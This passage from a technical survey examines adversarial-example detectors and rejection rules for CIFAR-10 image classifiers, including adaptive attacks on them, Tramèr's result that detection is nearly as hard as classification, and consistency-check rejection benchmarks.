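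The true class is unknown at test time, so Pang and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate its probability. In the table, using this estimate improved accuracy by less than one point over using the highest probability.

The smallest ℓ∞ change they found that fooled both the classifier and the extra network was, on average, about 2.6 times as large as the change needed to fool the classifier alone. However, an attack counted as a success only if its rectified confidence exceeded the median for training pictures. That is much harder than passing a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly labelled pictures, so the extra network's real advantage is probably smaller.

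### Adversarially trained detectors

Another approach is to make the detectors themselves robust, as Yin and colleagues did in 2020. They used one detector per class, each returning a score h_i(x) for how well the picture fits class i. They trained the "dog" detector, for example, to give real dogs a high score, and to give pictures of other classes a low score even after the worst perturbation within the budget.

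They built two defences from these detectors. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label rejects the picture if its score is too low. The generative version picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, without using a separate classifier, and rejects the picture if that score is too low.

Yin and colleagues had tested this defence with a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold because it was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and because maximising a detector's score without a perturbation limit produced recognisable pictures of its class.

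Against the integrated version, their attack first made the classifier return a wrong label, then raised whichever wrong-class detector score was highest. If the classifier's label was "dog", the attack might raise the "truck" detector's score, while the "dog" detector, which alone decided whether to accept the picture, still rejected it.

The attack on the generative version only raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose an image of a cat has detector scores of (5, 1, 0) for cat, dog and truck. Under this objective, moving the scores to (9, 5, 0) is a larger improvement than moving them to (2, 3, 0), even though only the second changes the label.

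Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class t at a time. For the generative version, they first raised

h_t(x') − max_{i≠t} h_i(x')

until class t had a small lead, then raised h_t(x') to get past the rejection threshold. For the integrated version, the first stage used the classifier's logits instead. They ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result.

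| Version, CIFAR-10, 8/255, 5% false alarms | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

Both results are lower than those of plain adversarial training. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the remaining robustness is probably real.

The training method may explain part of the shortfall. It exposes the "dog" detector to perturbed cats and trucks but not to perturbed dogs, so it doesn't train the detector to keep a real dog's score high under attack. Tramèr and colleagues suggested training every detector on perturbed versions of every picture.

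The integrated version has an ordinary classifier and the generative version has only detectors, so neither is quite a detector on top of a robust classifier. Tramèr and colleagues' attack here controlled only the scores that determined the outcome, much as an attack on s2 would, and didn't use logit matching.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

A theoretical result gives a more general reason to doubt that a detector can add much. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector for budget ε can build an equally robust classifier for budget ε/2. Here, a detector is a classifier that may also reject inputs. It is robust on a picture if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within the budget.

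Suppose a detector handles a picture x robustly at 8/255, and x̂ is an attacked version of x at most 4/255 away. The new classifier first runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns its label, which is correct because x̂ is within 8/255 of x.

If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within 4/255 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. At least one such picture exists, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted picture the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from x, so its label is correct too. The same argument shows that a code that can detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

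The theorem doesn't give a practical classifier because the new classifier has to search for an accepted picture nearby. For a neural network, this is a non-convex optimisation problem that nobody can solve reliably. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because the new classifier needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that data limits robustness more than computation does. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training pictures, but they do much worse on test pictures. This part of the argument would be weaker if extra computation at test time turned out to improve robustness greatly.

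Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, comparing their claimed robustness with that of the best robust classifiers at half the perturbation budget. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector was reported to reach at least 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45.

The noise test passed the check. Its claims implied at least 66% at 8/255, and the best classifier trained without extra data reached 79% at 4/255. But logit matching had already defeated the test, so a claim can pass this check and still be wrong.

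The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any picture that has a differently labelled picture within ε/2. Suppose the detector accepted an attacked picture x̂ with a wrong label, at distance ε from the original picture x. Then every picture within ε/2 of x̂ would have that same wrong label, including the one halfway between x̂ and x. But the halfway picture is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier's labels are correct, so the detector can't have accepted x̂.

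The price is clean accuracy, which may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector also rejects unattacked pictures near a class boundary.

For defences with mathematical guarantees, the two directions agree well with practice. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the best certified detector guaranteed 37% at 8/255.

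By the converse, an ideal search could turn the leading RobustBench model, which keeps 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 under known attacks, into a detector that handles the same share of images at 16/255.

### Robust classifiers that can reject

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) built a practical version of that detector. It runs ten steps of PGD within a small radius of each submitted picture and rejects the picture if the label changes. With the radius they used, 0.0055 (about 1.4/255), it rejects about 5% of the clean pictures that the network labels correctly. Under the converse, protecting against attacks at 8/255 would require a radius of 4/255, which would reject many more clean pictures.

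This consistency check was compared with other methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each defence faced a set of attacks designed for it. An image counted as handled if the system labelled the clean version correctly and no attack got a wrong label accepted. All the networks had been trained against perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | Rule for rejecting | Handled at 8/255 | Handled at 16/255 |
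|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | low confidence | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| TRADES | low confidence | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial | rectified confidence (Pang and colleagues) | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Confidence-calibrated | low confidence | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial | inconsistent label nearby | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES | inconsistent label nearby | 57.1% | 21.9% |

The consistency check handled about seven percentage points more images than rejecting by confidence did. Rectified confidence lost its small advantage once the attacks targeted it.

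Training the rejection rule together with the classifier hasn't worked well so far. In *ATRO*, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) applied the adversarial training objective to both at once. Pang and colleagues tested this method at 8/255 and measured 36.04% accuracy on accepted images, compared with 57.30% for plain adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

The attacks on the consistency check bear on Tramèr's second question because their objectives directly target the detector's condition. The strongest one searches for a picture for which the network gives a wrong class high probability both before and after the detector's PGD steps. Another ignores those steps and only raises the wrong class's probability. The table shows how many pictures the consistency check still handled.

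| Dataset, training | AutoAttack | Confident wrong label | Confident wrong label, before and after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 60.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.5% | 57.4% | 57.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers), adversarial | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 98.1% | 98.4% | 95.8% |

On CIFAR-10, attacks that optimised only for confidence worked almost as well as those that used the full objective. This fits the idea that a robust classifier's confident labels also tend to be stable. The idea doesn't fully apply to the noise test, which also penalises too much confidence, and on MNIST the full objective was clearly better.

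Every row shows more pictures handled under AutoAttack than under the best adapted attack, by up to 7.5 points, because AutoAttack is designed only to change the label. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) mainly uses AutoAttack to compare training methods for classifiers that reject uncertain pictures, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Such results may be a few points too favourable to methods whose rejection rule an attacker could target.

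All these figures count the rejection of an attacked picture as a success, which can hide a serious weakness. In a self-driving car, an attacker may only need to make the system reject a speed limit sign. Chen and colleagues found that on MNIST, the confidence-calibrated network succeeded by this measure on 75.50% of pictures at a budget of 0.4, but for 99.30% of pictures it rejected at least one version changed by no more than 0.02.

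The consistency check held up much better against tiny changes. Counting rejections of pictures changed by up to 0.8/255 as errors barely affected its score on CIFAR-10. But when Chen and colleagues counted every rejection within 8/255 as an error, the share of pictures handled correctly fell to at most 44.4% with adversarial training and 45.9% with TRADES.
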